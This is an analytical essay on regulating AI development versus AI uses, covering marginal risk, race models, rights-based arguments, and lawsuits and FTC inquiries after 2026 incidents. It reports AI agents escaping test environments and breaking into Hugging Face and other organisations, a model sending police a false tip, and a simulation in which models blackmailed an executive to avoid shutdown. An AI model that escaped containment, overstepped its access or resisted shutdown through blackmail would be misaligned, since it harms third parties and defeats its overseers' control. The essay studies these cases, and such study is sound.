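The firm wants any new law on AI to address marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools pose. Suppose a criminal gang has a 4% chance of crippling a hospital's computers this year with the tools it has now. A new model would raise the chance to 7% if the hospital did nothing, but the hospital uses the same model to find and repair its weak points, which lowers the chance to 5%. The marginal risk is one percentage point, and a legislator who attributes the whole 5% to the model will regulate it too heavily. If the repairs had lowered the chance to 3%, keeping the model off the market would have made the hospital less safe.

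In its roadmap, a16z claims that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in cybersecurity because it helps both attackers and defenders. That doesn't follow, because a tool that helps both sides can still help one more. The firm itself expects AI to let people with little skill attack critical infrastructure. Defenders may also benefit at different speeds. A large hospital might repair its systems within a week of getting a new model, while a small clinic might take a year.

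Marginal risk is easiest to apply to misuse. Criminals attacked hospitals before AI, so researchers can measure how much AI has changed the risk. The concept is less helpful for losing control of a superintelligence. No existing tool can take over from its owners, so AI would add all of that risk, and the dispute is over whether the risk exists and how much evidence a legislature needs before acting. Waiting for evidence does little harm if the first cases are small frauds, but it would leave no chance to act if the first clear case were human extinction.

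### AI as a normal technology

Academics as well as investors argue for focusing on uses. In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made a version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are not especially friendly to the industry; they worry about inequality and concentrated power, and they suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. But they expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, with people in control throughout. A year later, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) still treated their question of whether AI is normal as the fundamental one.

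Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model usually has too little information to identify a harmful request. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or stealing passwords, and the email could be the same. A developer that blocks such requests to stop thieves also loses honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on defences elsewhere, such as email filters and browser warnings. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of the materials, which also stops terrorists who don't use AI.

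When a system is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developer's or user's intentions, there is no criminal to prosecute. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then removed the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no measurement could determine whether a war will happen.

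Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that misalignment would lead to catastrophe. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They regard deception, where a system behaves well only while people are watching, as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to detect lies.

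This is a good argument about the power people choose to give a system, but it is much less reassuring about access a system gets without permission.

They also object to licences because they think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", such as the belief in uncontrollable superintelligence. Spending money on better defences restricts nobody. But the people a developer endangers also have freedoms, and they can reasonably reject the developer's belief that training is safe.

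Their own policy is resilience, which means preparing for shocks so that they do less damage, and it includes some rules on development. They support transparency duties for developers, accident reporting and whistleblower protection, because these would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. They reject most attempts to limit who can build powerful models, such as licences and bans on openly published models. They admit that open publication could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend that governments promote it cautiously and be ready to change course. Their position is therefore closer to California's frontier law than the slogan "regulate use, not development" suggests.

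*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls their view of AI "deeply wrong" but accepts that their policies may be right. It argues that because AI is so powerful, a country should not slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Someone can therefore expect superintelligence and still oppose limits on building it, although this argument is about rivals abroad and does little to address the risk of an accident at home.

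### Rules a legislature can take back

Frazier (2026) makes a libertarian version of the case in *The AI Future*, a commentary on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, complains that politicians have listened mostly to people who predict doom or endless abundance. He mentions that Lina Khan, as chair of the FTC, put the chance of an AI cataclysm at about 15%. He thinks legislators have meanwhile neglected duller questions, such as how judges should treat AI evidence and how schools should teach writing.

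Frazier would have governments run pilot programs, measure the results and let laws expire unless legislators renew them. Expiry dates address a common libertarian worry that governments keep emergency powers after the emergency is over. He would also protect people's freedom to think, work and exchange information from unnecessary interference, even when that interference is popular.

Frazier wants leaders who can admit, "We tried this. It did not work. We are adjusting." That is a sensible way to govern when people can recover from a failure, but if Yudkowsky is right, nobody would be left to adjust after the first serious one. Frazier's method also doesn't rule out regulating development, and his essay is a better argument for temporary rules than for none. Congress could require safety plans from frontier developers for five years and then decide whether the requirement had been worth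 the trouble.

### Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord

The Trump administration's written policy is close to this fourth position. On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an AI order because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). On 2 June he signed a revised version as Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

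Trump ordered security agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit to develop or release a model. The order relies on criminal law to regulate uses, and directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who break into computers with AI.

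The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that developers could decline to take part and noted that the order didn't itself define a covered frontier model. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, so a model that a company intends only for internal use might never be reviewed.

The administration has not always relied on cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Other developers can plan for a written rule more easily than for an order to one company about one model, which is what Yudkowsky meant when he asked for lawful force to be predictable.

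On 29 September, Trump met AI executives at the White House, and their companies signed a voluntary accord. They promised to introduce safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks and the creation of chemical weapons, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The companies also agreed to call AI "superintelligence", Trump's preferred term, which extends the word to products already on sale.

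Existing law gives such a promise some force. If a company tells the public that it has a safety system and doesn't have one, the FTC can investigate it for deceiving customers. But companies can reduce this risk by promising less, so enforcement gives them a reason to keep their promises vague.

Trump said the week before that he would "only encourage AI" and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to".

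### Harm before any sale

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to City & State PA (2026). Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson said that every major AI lab had identified the problem (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The table lists four incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its last row covers three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed together in July, as Anadolu Agency reported.

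| Incident | Who bore the harm | Were they customers of the product? | Was the model on sale? | Law or inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 (OpenAI) | Hugging Face and the owners of five datasets | No | The main one was an internal prototype | Questions from 15 states; suits by a non-profit, Florida and California |
| Australian government website, June 2026 (OpenAI) | The government, and possibly people whose health data it held | No | California blames testing and development | Florida's and California's suits |
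| RubyGems, a store of shared software (OpenAI) | The service, and possibly programmers who rely on it | No | California blames testing and development | Florida's and California's suits |
| OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI | No, the developer itself | No, experimental agents | California's suit |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | The organisations | No | One of three models was internal | FTC demand for documents on safety incidents |

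Some contacts did less damage. OpenAI's models also reached websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but the company says they obtained only public information (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

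The Hugging Face case is the clearest example of harm that consumer-protection rules were not designed for. OpenAI said in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the main model was a research prototype it didn't intend to release, and that the incident had no effect on its customers' data, so customers who cared only about their own accounts had no reason to leave OpenAI. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by refusing to buy the model, because it wasn't for sale.

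Even officials mistakenly described the incident as a product release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* accused OpenAI of having "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, although the main model had escaped from a test and its developer had no plans to release it.

The Australian case also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They expect AI accidents, like most nuclear power plant accidents, to cause harm mainly in the country that failed to regulate the technology's use, which gives each country its own reason to be careful. If California's allegation is true, an American company's agents obtained non-public data from a government in Australia. The accident was small, but Australia could not have prevented it by regulating how Australians use AI.

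### When the developer is the user

Perault's supporters can reasonably reply that testing a model is a way of using it, so OpenAI was the user when the agents broke into Hugging Face, and a law on harmful uses can apply to it. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chair of the FTC, made a similar argument in September, suggesting that developers who instruct agents in hacking tests should be liable for harm if the tests lead to real break-ins, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. In its guide to liability, a16z proposes that courts presume a model's user is responsible for what it produces on request. That presumption mostly protects developers, but in this case OpenAI was both the developer and the user.

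The reply saves the principle but also removes much of the difference between regulating uses and regulating development. If an internal test counts as a use, then a law on dangerous uses could require secure test environments, constant monitoring and a written plan before the test begins. Supporters of frontier safety laws ask for much the same things. They and Perault would then disagree mainly about whether to require precautions beforehand or punish careless companies afterward.

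Ferguson also compared AI to a tool that does what someone tells it to. OpenAI told its agents to take a test, and nobody has claimed that it told them to attack Hugging Face. A guard dog that jumps a fence and bites a passer-by is a closer comparison. The owner didn't order the attack, but the law can still make the owner pay damages.

### Which laws could apply

Computer-crime law is the obvious existing law to apply first. California's statute prohibits "intentionally" getting into computers without permission, and a developer will argue that it didn't intend the break-in. In late September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under this statute and the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI called the case meritless. The group doesn't claim to have been a victim, according to California Political Review's *Advocates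 sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), so the court may have to decide whether the group can sue.

Hugging Face, the actual victim, indicated that it would not. In July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for its records of the agents' behavior and for $100 million in computing power to work on cyber defence (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, later agreed to buy Hugging Face. A company in that position may prefer a private arrangement to a lawsuit. That can compensate the victim, but it doesn't oblige the developer to protect anyone else.

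Public nuisance is the branch of existing law closest to the example of the factory across the road. It covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and it doesn't require a sale. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments, a cost that an economist would call an externality.

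In its suit against OpenAI, California argues that the harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI has complained that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

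The fines would matter much less than an order to change how OpenAI works. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. A court could count violations in ways that produce a larger total, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

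Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to forbid OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. If he wins, OpenAI will need something like a licence to train a model, even without new legislation. Relying on the courts may therefore lead judges to regulate development one company at a time, although opponents of frontier legislation sometimes assume it would leave development unregulated. Under a statute, every developer would at least know in advance what it had to do.

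The federal inquiry is more closely tied to consumers. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and demands records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Deception is probably the easier charge to apply to testing, if a company told customers that its tests were secure when it knew they weren't. An unfairness charge fits a break-in at another business less well because it is based on injury to consumers. The FTC has not announced finding any violation.

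Existing law applies more clearly to harm to users. By mid-November at least eight states had sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and gives adults dangerous advice, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Consumer law was written for cases like these, which concern a product on the market and the people who use it.

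### What the courts would not find out

All of these laws depend on someone discovering the harm. California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told the company about the attack. By the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents but had told investigators there were more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of them were successful attacks, but an outsider who knew only about the published ones would have missed most of the evidence about how often containment fails. Even someone who opposes other rules on development therefore has a good reason to accept Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for transparency and accident reports.

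Some of the firm's proposals would also weaken the lawsuits that the position relies on. In its guide, a16z suggests that legislators consider capping damages and barring claims after a fixed period from a product's commercial release. It also thinks leaving some cases to public enforcers could deter weak lawsuits. These measures would protect start-ups from ruinous claims. But a cap would make even a rich developer effectively judgment-proof for any harm beyond the limit. The time limit wouldn't work for an internal prototype that never goes on sale, because it has no commercial release date.

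The threat of legal action and bad publicity probably changes companies' behavior. After the incidents, OpenAI strengthened its test environments, paused training of its latest models and delayed a release, all before any court had ordered it to. That is evidence for the fourth position, but the changes may not have been enough. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run. The company's systems detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before a person stopped it.

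### From a break-in to extinction

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to its customers, and reported no effect on other customers' models or data. The company survived, its investigators reconstructed what happened, and several public authorities could ask questions. None of the reported break-ins killed anyone. Existing law can be useful against harms of this size even when it is imperfect, because a court can compensate the victims and the developer can do better next time.

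The incidents settle one disputed point by showing that agents can harm third parties during development, without any customer using the model and without the developer intending harm. A person who accepts that the law may protect neighbours from a factory now has real examples of how a test can affect strangers. The incidents do not establish how much harm could reach strangers in this way.

More than 80 losses of control without a catastrophe don't show that the risk from each was negligible. If each had carried a 3.7% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through 80 of them safely (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). The real risk was surely far lower, because nobody has shown that these models could have killed everyone even if they had tried. For the same reason, their record is poor evidence about a future model that could.

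The incidents also bear on a16z's demand for evidence of marginal risk. Human hackers broke into companies long before AI, and existing law covers them, but an ordinary hacking tool doesn't choose a target that its owner never gave it. The firm's own roadmap lists the ability to evade human control as something a federal office might test for, and several developers have now seen models do it. Under the marginal-risk standard, Congress could justify a rule on how securely companies test their most capable models, but it would need much more evidence, or a different standard, to justify a ban.

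## Whether a risk of extinction is an externality that justifies coercion

Extinction is a possible harm, whereas the break-ins of 2026 happened and a factory's neighbours breathe its smoke every day. Supporters of a ban, of binding rules and of payment for risk all treat the chance of extinction as an externality, like the smoke. Someone who accepts rules on factory smoke can still reject that comparison, for several reasons.

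### Developers who would die too

A factory owner can avoid the factory's smoke by living upwind, but nobody who works at an AI company can escape human extinction. It may therefore seem that developers already have every reason to be careful.

AI developers have a reason to avoid extinction, since they would die too, but their own expected loss is tiny compared with the world's. Suppose a company with 1,000 staff runs a 1% risk of killing everyone. At the American figure of $10 million per life, the staff's expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × $10 million = $100 million. Even if everyone else's life is valued at only $1 million, the world's expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion × $1 million = $80 trillion. The people making the decision therefore bear about 1/800,000 of the expected harm.

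Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. By that measure, an engineer who stands to make $2 million from a successful model has good reason to accept the risk. The figure comes from decisions about much smaller risks, and a rich engineer might want far more than $100,000. But even if the staff valued their lives a hundred times as highly, they would bear only $10 billion of the $80 trillion.

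Most people also care about others, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), imagines someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet. They think there is a 1% chance that it is the dangerous one, but cancelling it would badly damage their career. If they care ten times as much about humanity's future as about their career, a 1% risk to humanity matters to them as much as losing a tenth of their career. Cancelling could easily do more damage to their career than that. Grace adds that the catastrophe may be decades away, so the person could enjoy the rewards first.

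### How a race weakens the fear of death

The arithmetic so far applies to a case in which one company decides whether humanity takes the risk. If a rival will take it anyway, dropping out protects nobody, so even a developer that fears extinction has less reason to stop.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up. In their model, each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s, using the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

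A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

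s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, they choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0 | Any | 0% |

Every team in the table counts a disaster as a total loss, yet some run an 80% risk of one. Even mild rivalry can produce a high risk if skill matters little and cutting corners matters a lot, as in the fifth row. When teams do not care who wins, fear of disaster is enough protection. The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and do not describe any real company. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by giving up speed, which Yudkowsky would deny.

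In the model, transparency can raise the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if the teams know how capable they all are. A law that makes companies publish their precautions need not have this effect, but a law that reveals which company is ahead might.

In a newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. They do so because, as Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hurt a company whether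 or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose two companies each think AGI is worth 100 to the winner but has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each would lose 200. Even a company certain to win should expect to lose 20, since 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. But if the other company is going ahead anyway, a company that stays out should expect to lose 80. Joining the race adds half the winner's expected gain, 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30, which reduces the expected loss to 50. Both therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did.

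With these numbers, each company would stop if it were certain the other had stopped. A rule that binds both would give them that certainty. A company can therefore sincerely ask for regulation because it wants to survive, and not only, as Stigler's theory suggests, to ruin smaller competitors.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result and calls these conditions the "suicide region". It rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence, where fear of a shared catastrophe is supposed to hold both sides back. More competitors make things worse in the 2026 model, but Polborn's *Competitively irresponsible* (2025) finds that extra players reduce recklessness, and that the most reckless player determines how much danger everyone faces. In both models, though, the danger comes from competition, which can begin with a single rival.

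Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in a racer's interest, because people overestimate the gains from winning and because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a well-informed developer would be more careful than these models predict. But it would still be weighing its own losses, and strangers would bear nearly all of the harm.

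### When a risk counts as a harm

Most training runs will hurt nobody, and a state that can forbid anything that might cause harm can forbid nearly anything. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard wanted the law to act only against threats that were "palpable, immediate, and direct", because he feared that vague and future dangers would excuse every kind of tyranny. That fear is reasonable, but his rule depends on having time to act after a threat becomes clear and before it kills people. A superintelligence that hid its intentions might leave no time.

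The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick took risk more seriously. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), he describes rights as a boundary around each person and asks why others should not be allowed to cross it whenever they pay for the damage.

One of his answers concerns fairness. Suppose a company would pay up to $1,000 to do something to a man who would accept $200 to allow it. In a negotiation, they would share the $800 difference. If the company acts first and then pays just enough to compensate him, it keeps the whole $800.

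Another reason to prohibit an act, rather than allow it with compensation, is the fear it causes. A man who hears that somebody broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think it a good bargain. But if a stranger tells him that his own arm may be broken next, for the same amount, he will spend the month afraid. The stranger might compensate the people he attacks, but nobody compensates those who were afraid and escaped. Nozick concludes that the public has an interest in preventing such acts, even if every victim is fully compensated.

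Nozick also points out that some injuries may be impossible to compensate, so a rule allowing them only if the victims are compensated would in effect forbid them. Extinction is the plainest case. A developer could pay people beforehand, but the fair price would be whatever they would have agreed to, and Nozick thought it almost impossible to find that price without negotiating.

These arguments are strongest against an act that is certain or likely to injure someone. Nozick acknowledged that small risks are a serious problem for a theory of rights. Making toast has a tiny chance of burning down the house next door, but nobody thinks the neighbour may forbid it. *Risk Ethics* makes the same point about driving and considers a probability threshold below which a right no longer applies. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, also finds an unlimited right against risk implausible, but does not conclude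 that people may impose whatever risks they like.

The risk from aircraft in Soares's argument for paying people in advance is well below any sensible limit. Suppose overflights give each resident a 1 in 10 million chance of dying in a year. A 1% chance of extinction gives everyone a risk 100,000 times as large, so someone who would allow all the flights could consistently object to it. If the chance of extinction were also 1 in 10 million, no individual would have much of a complaint, but an economist would still charge the developer for the 800 expected deaths. The argument from rights therefore requires a higher probability of extinction than the argument from externalities does.

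How abnormal a harm would be may matter as well as how probable it is. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) distinguishes the two. A plane hits a house only if something goes wrong, such as an engine failure. If somebody fires a revolver with one bullet in a thousand chambers at a stranger, nothing has to go wrong for the stranger to die. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone in the normal course of pursuing its goals, which would make the risk like that of the revolver. Narayanan and Kapoor think a catastrophe would require a series of blunders by the AI's owners, which would make the risk more like that of the plane. People who agree about rights can still disagree about AI because they expect it to fail in different ways.

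The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a more practical test in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). He argues that multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, as engineers usually do, leaves out much of what matters morally. In his view, everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Air travel comes close to meeting this test, because most people under the flight paths can fly or receive goods that came by air, and regulators keep the risk low. A company that takes most of the profit from AI while everyone shares the danger would not meet it, but it might if it shared the benefits widely enough and had done what it could to lower the risk.

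Nozick also thought a dominant protection agency could forbid individuals to enforce their own rights by dangerous methods. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that, in his view, the agency would owe those individuals compensation. By similar reasoning, a libertarian might support a ban on superintelligence and still want the public to compensate people whose work the ban ended.

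### Telling real externalities from invented ones

Almost any activity bothers somebody, and an opponent can usually describe the bother as an external cost. A king who believed that heresy would bring divine punishment on his whole kingdom would have seen suppressing it as preventing an enormous externality. Claims about extinction are especially open to this abuse, because the size of the harm can make up for almost any lack of evidence. At $1 million per life, a 1 in 1 billion chance of killing eight billion people comes to $8 million of expected harm. A claim that nobody can disprove could therefore be enough to stop a small company's project.

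A public standard has to exclude such claims without waiting for people to die. It could start by counting only harms that the law already forbids people to inflict on each other, such as death, injury and theft, which would exclude offence and dislike of a new technology. The person claiming the harm should also have to explain how it would happen, in enough detail for a critic to look for evidence against it. The king's theory of heresy fails this test, since no observation could have changed his mind. People with no stake in the outcome should be able to examine the evidence, and a harsh restriction should require more evidence than a mild one.

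The amount of evidence needed depends on the purpose. Scientists put the burden of proof on whoever claims that something exists, which keeps errors out of textbooks. Hansson argues that a government would be irrational to ignore every sign of danger that falls short of this standard. He gives the example of a man who checks a revolver and says he knows it is empty. If someone else then points it at the man's head and asks to pull the trigger, he will sensibly refuse, because he now has more to lose by being wrong, even though his evidence hasn't changed.

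Some real harms never become visible. In another of Hansson's examples, a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. That means five more cases, but no study of the group could distinguish the increase from chance. A government that waited for identifiable victims would never act on such a harm. Hansson would accept less evidence for a policy than for a textbook, but he would still require more than suspicion, and he wants scientists to assess the evidence just as carefully.

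Other researchers can check some of the evidence about AI. In a 2025 simulation, Anthropic had a model manage a company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and the model threatened to expose him. Most other leading models also resorted to blackmail in most trials. Researchers can repeat this test and criticise its design. The result supports the claim that a model can act harmfully without being instructed to, but the situation was artificial and blackmail of this kind could not cause human extinction. The claim that AI could cause extinction also depends on theory and experts' estimates, which critics can challenge but nobody can check by repeating an experiment.

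### Losing to AI in a fair market

Some people fear that AI will push humanity aside by being cheaper and better at everything, without killing anyone. Mill would not have counted this as the kind of harm that justifies coercion. He observed that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's disappointment. In his view, society gives the losers no right to be protected from this loss and should step in only if the winner used force, fraud or treachery.

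Economists call a loss that reaches people only through prices a pecuniary externality. In an example from Grace's AI Impacts page, a client can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. Suppose the AI costs $100 to run and the human lawyer could earn $6,000 elsewhere in the same time. If the client chooses the AI, the lawyer loses $4,000 and the client saves $9,900, so together they gain $5,900. Smoke that makes a neighbour ill is different, because the illness gives nobody a matching benefit. The lawyer may have a good claim to help from the state, but forbidding the sale would eliminate the gain that could pay for that help.

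Suppose the same thing happens in nearly every occupation. Wages collapse, and AI systems or their owners outbid ordinary people for land and electricity. Nozick says in a footnote that an act that makes others worse off may be prohibited only if it also crosses the boundary of their rights. By that standard, humanity could lose control of its future through millions of lawful sales. That would be an existential catastrophe without an injury that the harm principle recognises. People who want to prevent it by law need another argument, for example that a society may decide democratically who holds power in it.

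However, price changes balance out only if people receive the gains, so the gap is smaller than it first looks. In the example, the client keeps the $9,900. But if AI systems came to own wealth and spend it on their own aims, people's losses would have no matching human gains. Nozick also thought property rights had limits, and that nobody could take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they liked for the water. A machine that bought up the world's farmland would be in much the same position.

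Apart from any concern about prices, Grace's client believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives and that paying such systems is gradually disempowering humanity. If those systems later use the money to seize what they cannot buy, the seizure would violate rights even though the sale did not. Mill's argument about poisons would then apply, and the law could restrict the sale because it might lead to such a seizure.

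| What happens | How people lose | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| An AI lawyer undercuts a human one | Lower earnings | Through prices |
| AI companies outbid households for electricity | Higher bills | Through prices |
| A mine run by AI poisons a river | Illness | Direct |
| AI systems trick people out of their land | Theft | Direct |
| AI kills people to avoid being switched off | Death | Direct |

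The harm principle therefore covers a superintelligence that kills or steals, but it does not directly support a law against AI that merely outperforms human workers. Sanders and Casar's bill does not distinguish between the two.

### Consent from eight billion people

No developer could get permission from everyone it endangers. Asking everyone alive, at one person per second, would take about 250 years. If one refusal were enough to stop a project, nobody could build a dam or an airport either. Anyone who demands unanimous consent for AI therefore has to explain why the same demand does not apply to other projects.

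Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts risks that people choose, such as eating fatty food, with societal risks, such as a gas terminal, which others tend to impose on them. Societies usually let elected officials decide on the second kind. This works fairly well for a gas terminal because the officials and their voters also live with the danger, and opponents can campaign to close the terminal or move away.

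Extinction removes the last two protections, because no later government could reverse the decision and there would be nowhere else to live. Democratic approval can still provide some justification if voters decide before each large increase in capability, since they can stop at any stage before the disaster. A single vote to allow superintelligence would provide much less.

No legislature has yet voted to accept the risk, and the absence of a law does not imply approval. In a Pew survey from February 2026, cited in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. This does not show that the public refuses consent, because someone can want slower progress and still oppose a ban.

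Even unanimous approval by Americans would cover only about 4% of the people at risk. A treaty would cover more, though some of the governments signing it would not represent their citizens. More than two billion of the people at risk are children, who are too young to consent by Mill's standard and almost none of whom can vote. Parents can make many decisions for their children, but few people think they may risk their children's lives for someone else's profit.

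Future generations are a harder case. In a lecture at the University of Tasmania, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, pointed out that people who are not yet born cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. If their lives count, a developer who risks extinction puts most of the potential harm on people who have no way to object.

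Philosophers disagree about whether the lives of future people count in this way. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, so extinction would wrong everyone alive but not people who never come to exist. On the total view, which adds up the wellbeing in all lives, their absence would be an enormous loss. Leigh finds it hard to believe that further lives worth living have no value. He also criticizes discounting future lives at the rates economists use for money. At 5% a year, one life today would be worth more than eight billion lives in 500 years.

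The case for regulation does not depend on whether future generations count. In most versions of Jones's model, spending at least 1% of national income each year on reducing AI risk is justified even if they are given no weight. A libertarian who thinks that only living people have rights must still consider the rights of the eight billion people alive today.

### From permission to duty

The harm principle permits a state to interfere in some cases but does not require it to. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI development because of the danger of extinction. They combine the right to life, which requires a state to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them, with the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law. Under that principle, a lack of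 full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against irreversible harm. They conclude that expert disagreement about the probability of extinction does not excuse a government from acting.

If Druzin and colleagues are right, supporters of relying on existing law would have to show that it protects life adequately, whereas now their opponents have to show why new rules are needed. But the argument depends on the disputed premise that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. Human rights treaties also bind a state mainly towards people within its jurisdiction, so someone in Kenya might struggle to use them against the United States. Even if a government has a duty to act, it could satisfy that duty with safety rules, a power to halt development or a ban, and it would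 also have to consider the lives that AI might save by improving medicine.

### Safety as a global public good

Leigh expects governments to do too little because human survival is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. If one country makes AI safer, every other country is safer too, so each government can hope that others will bear the cost.

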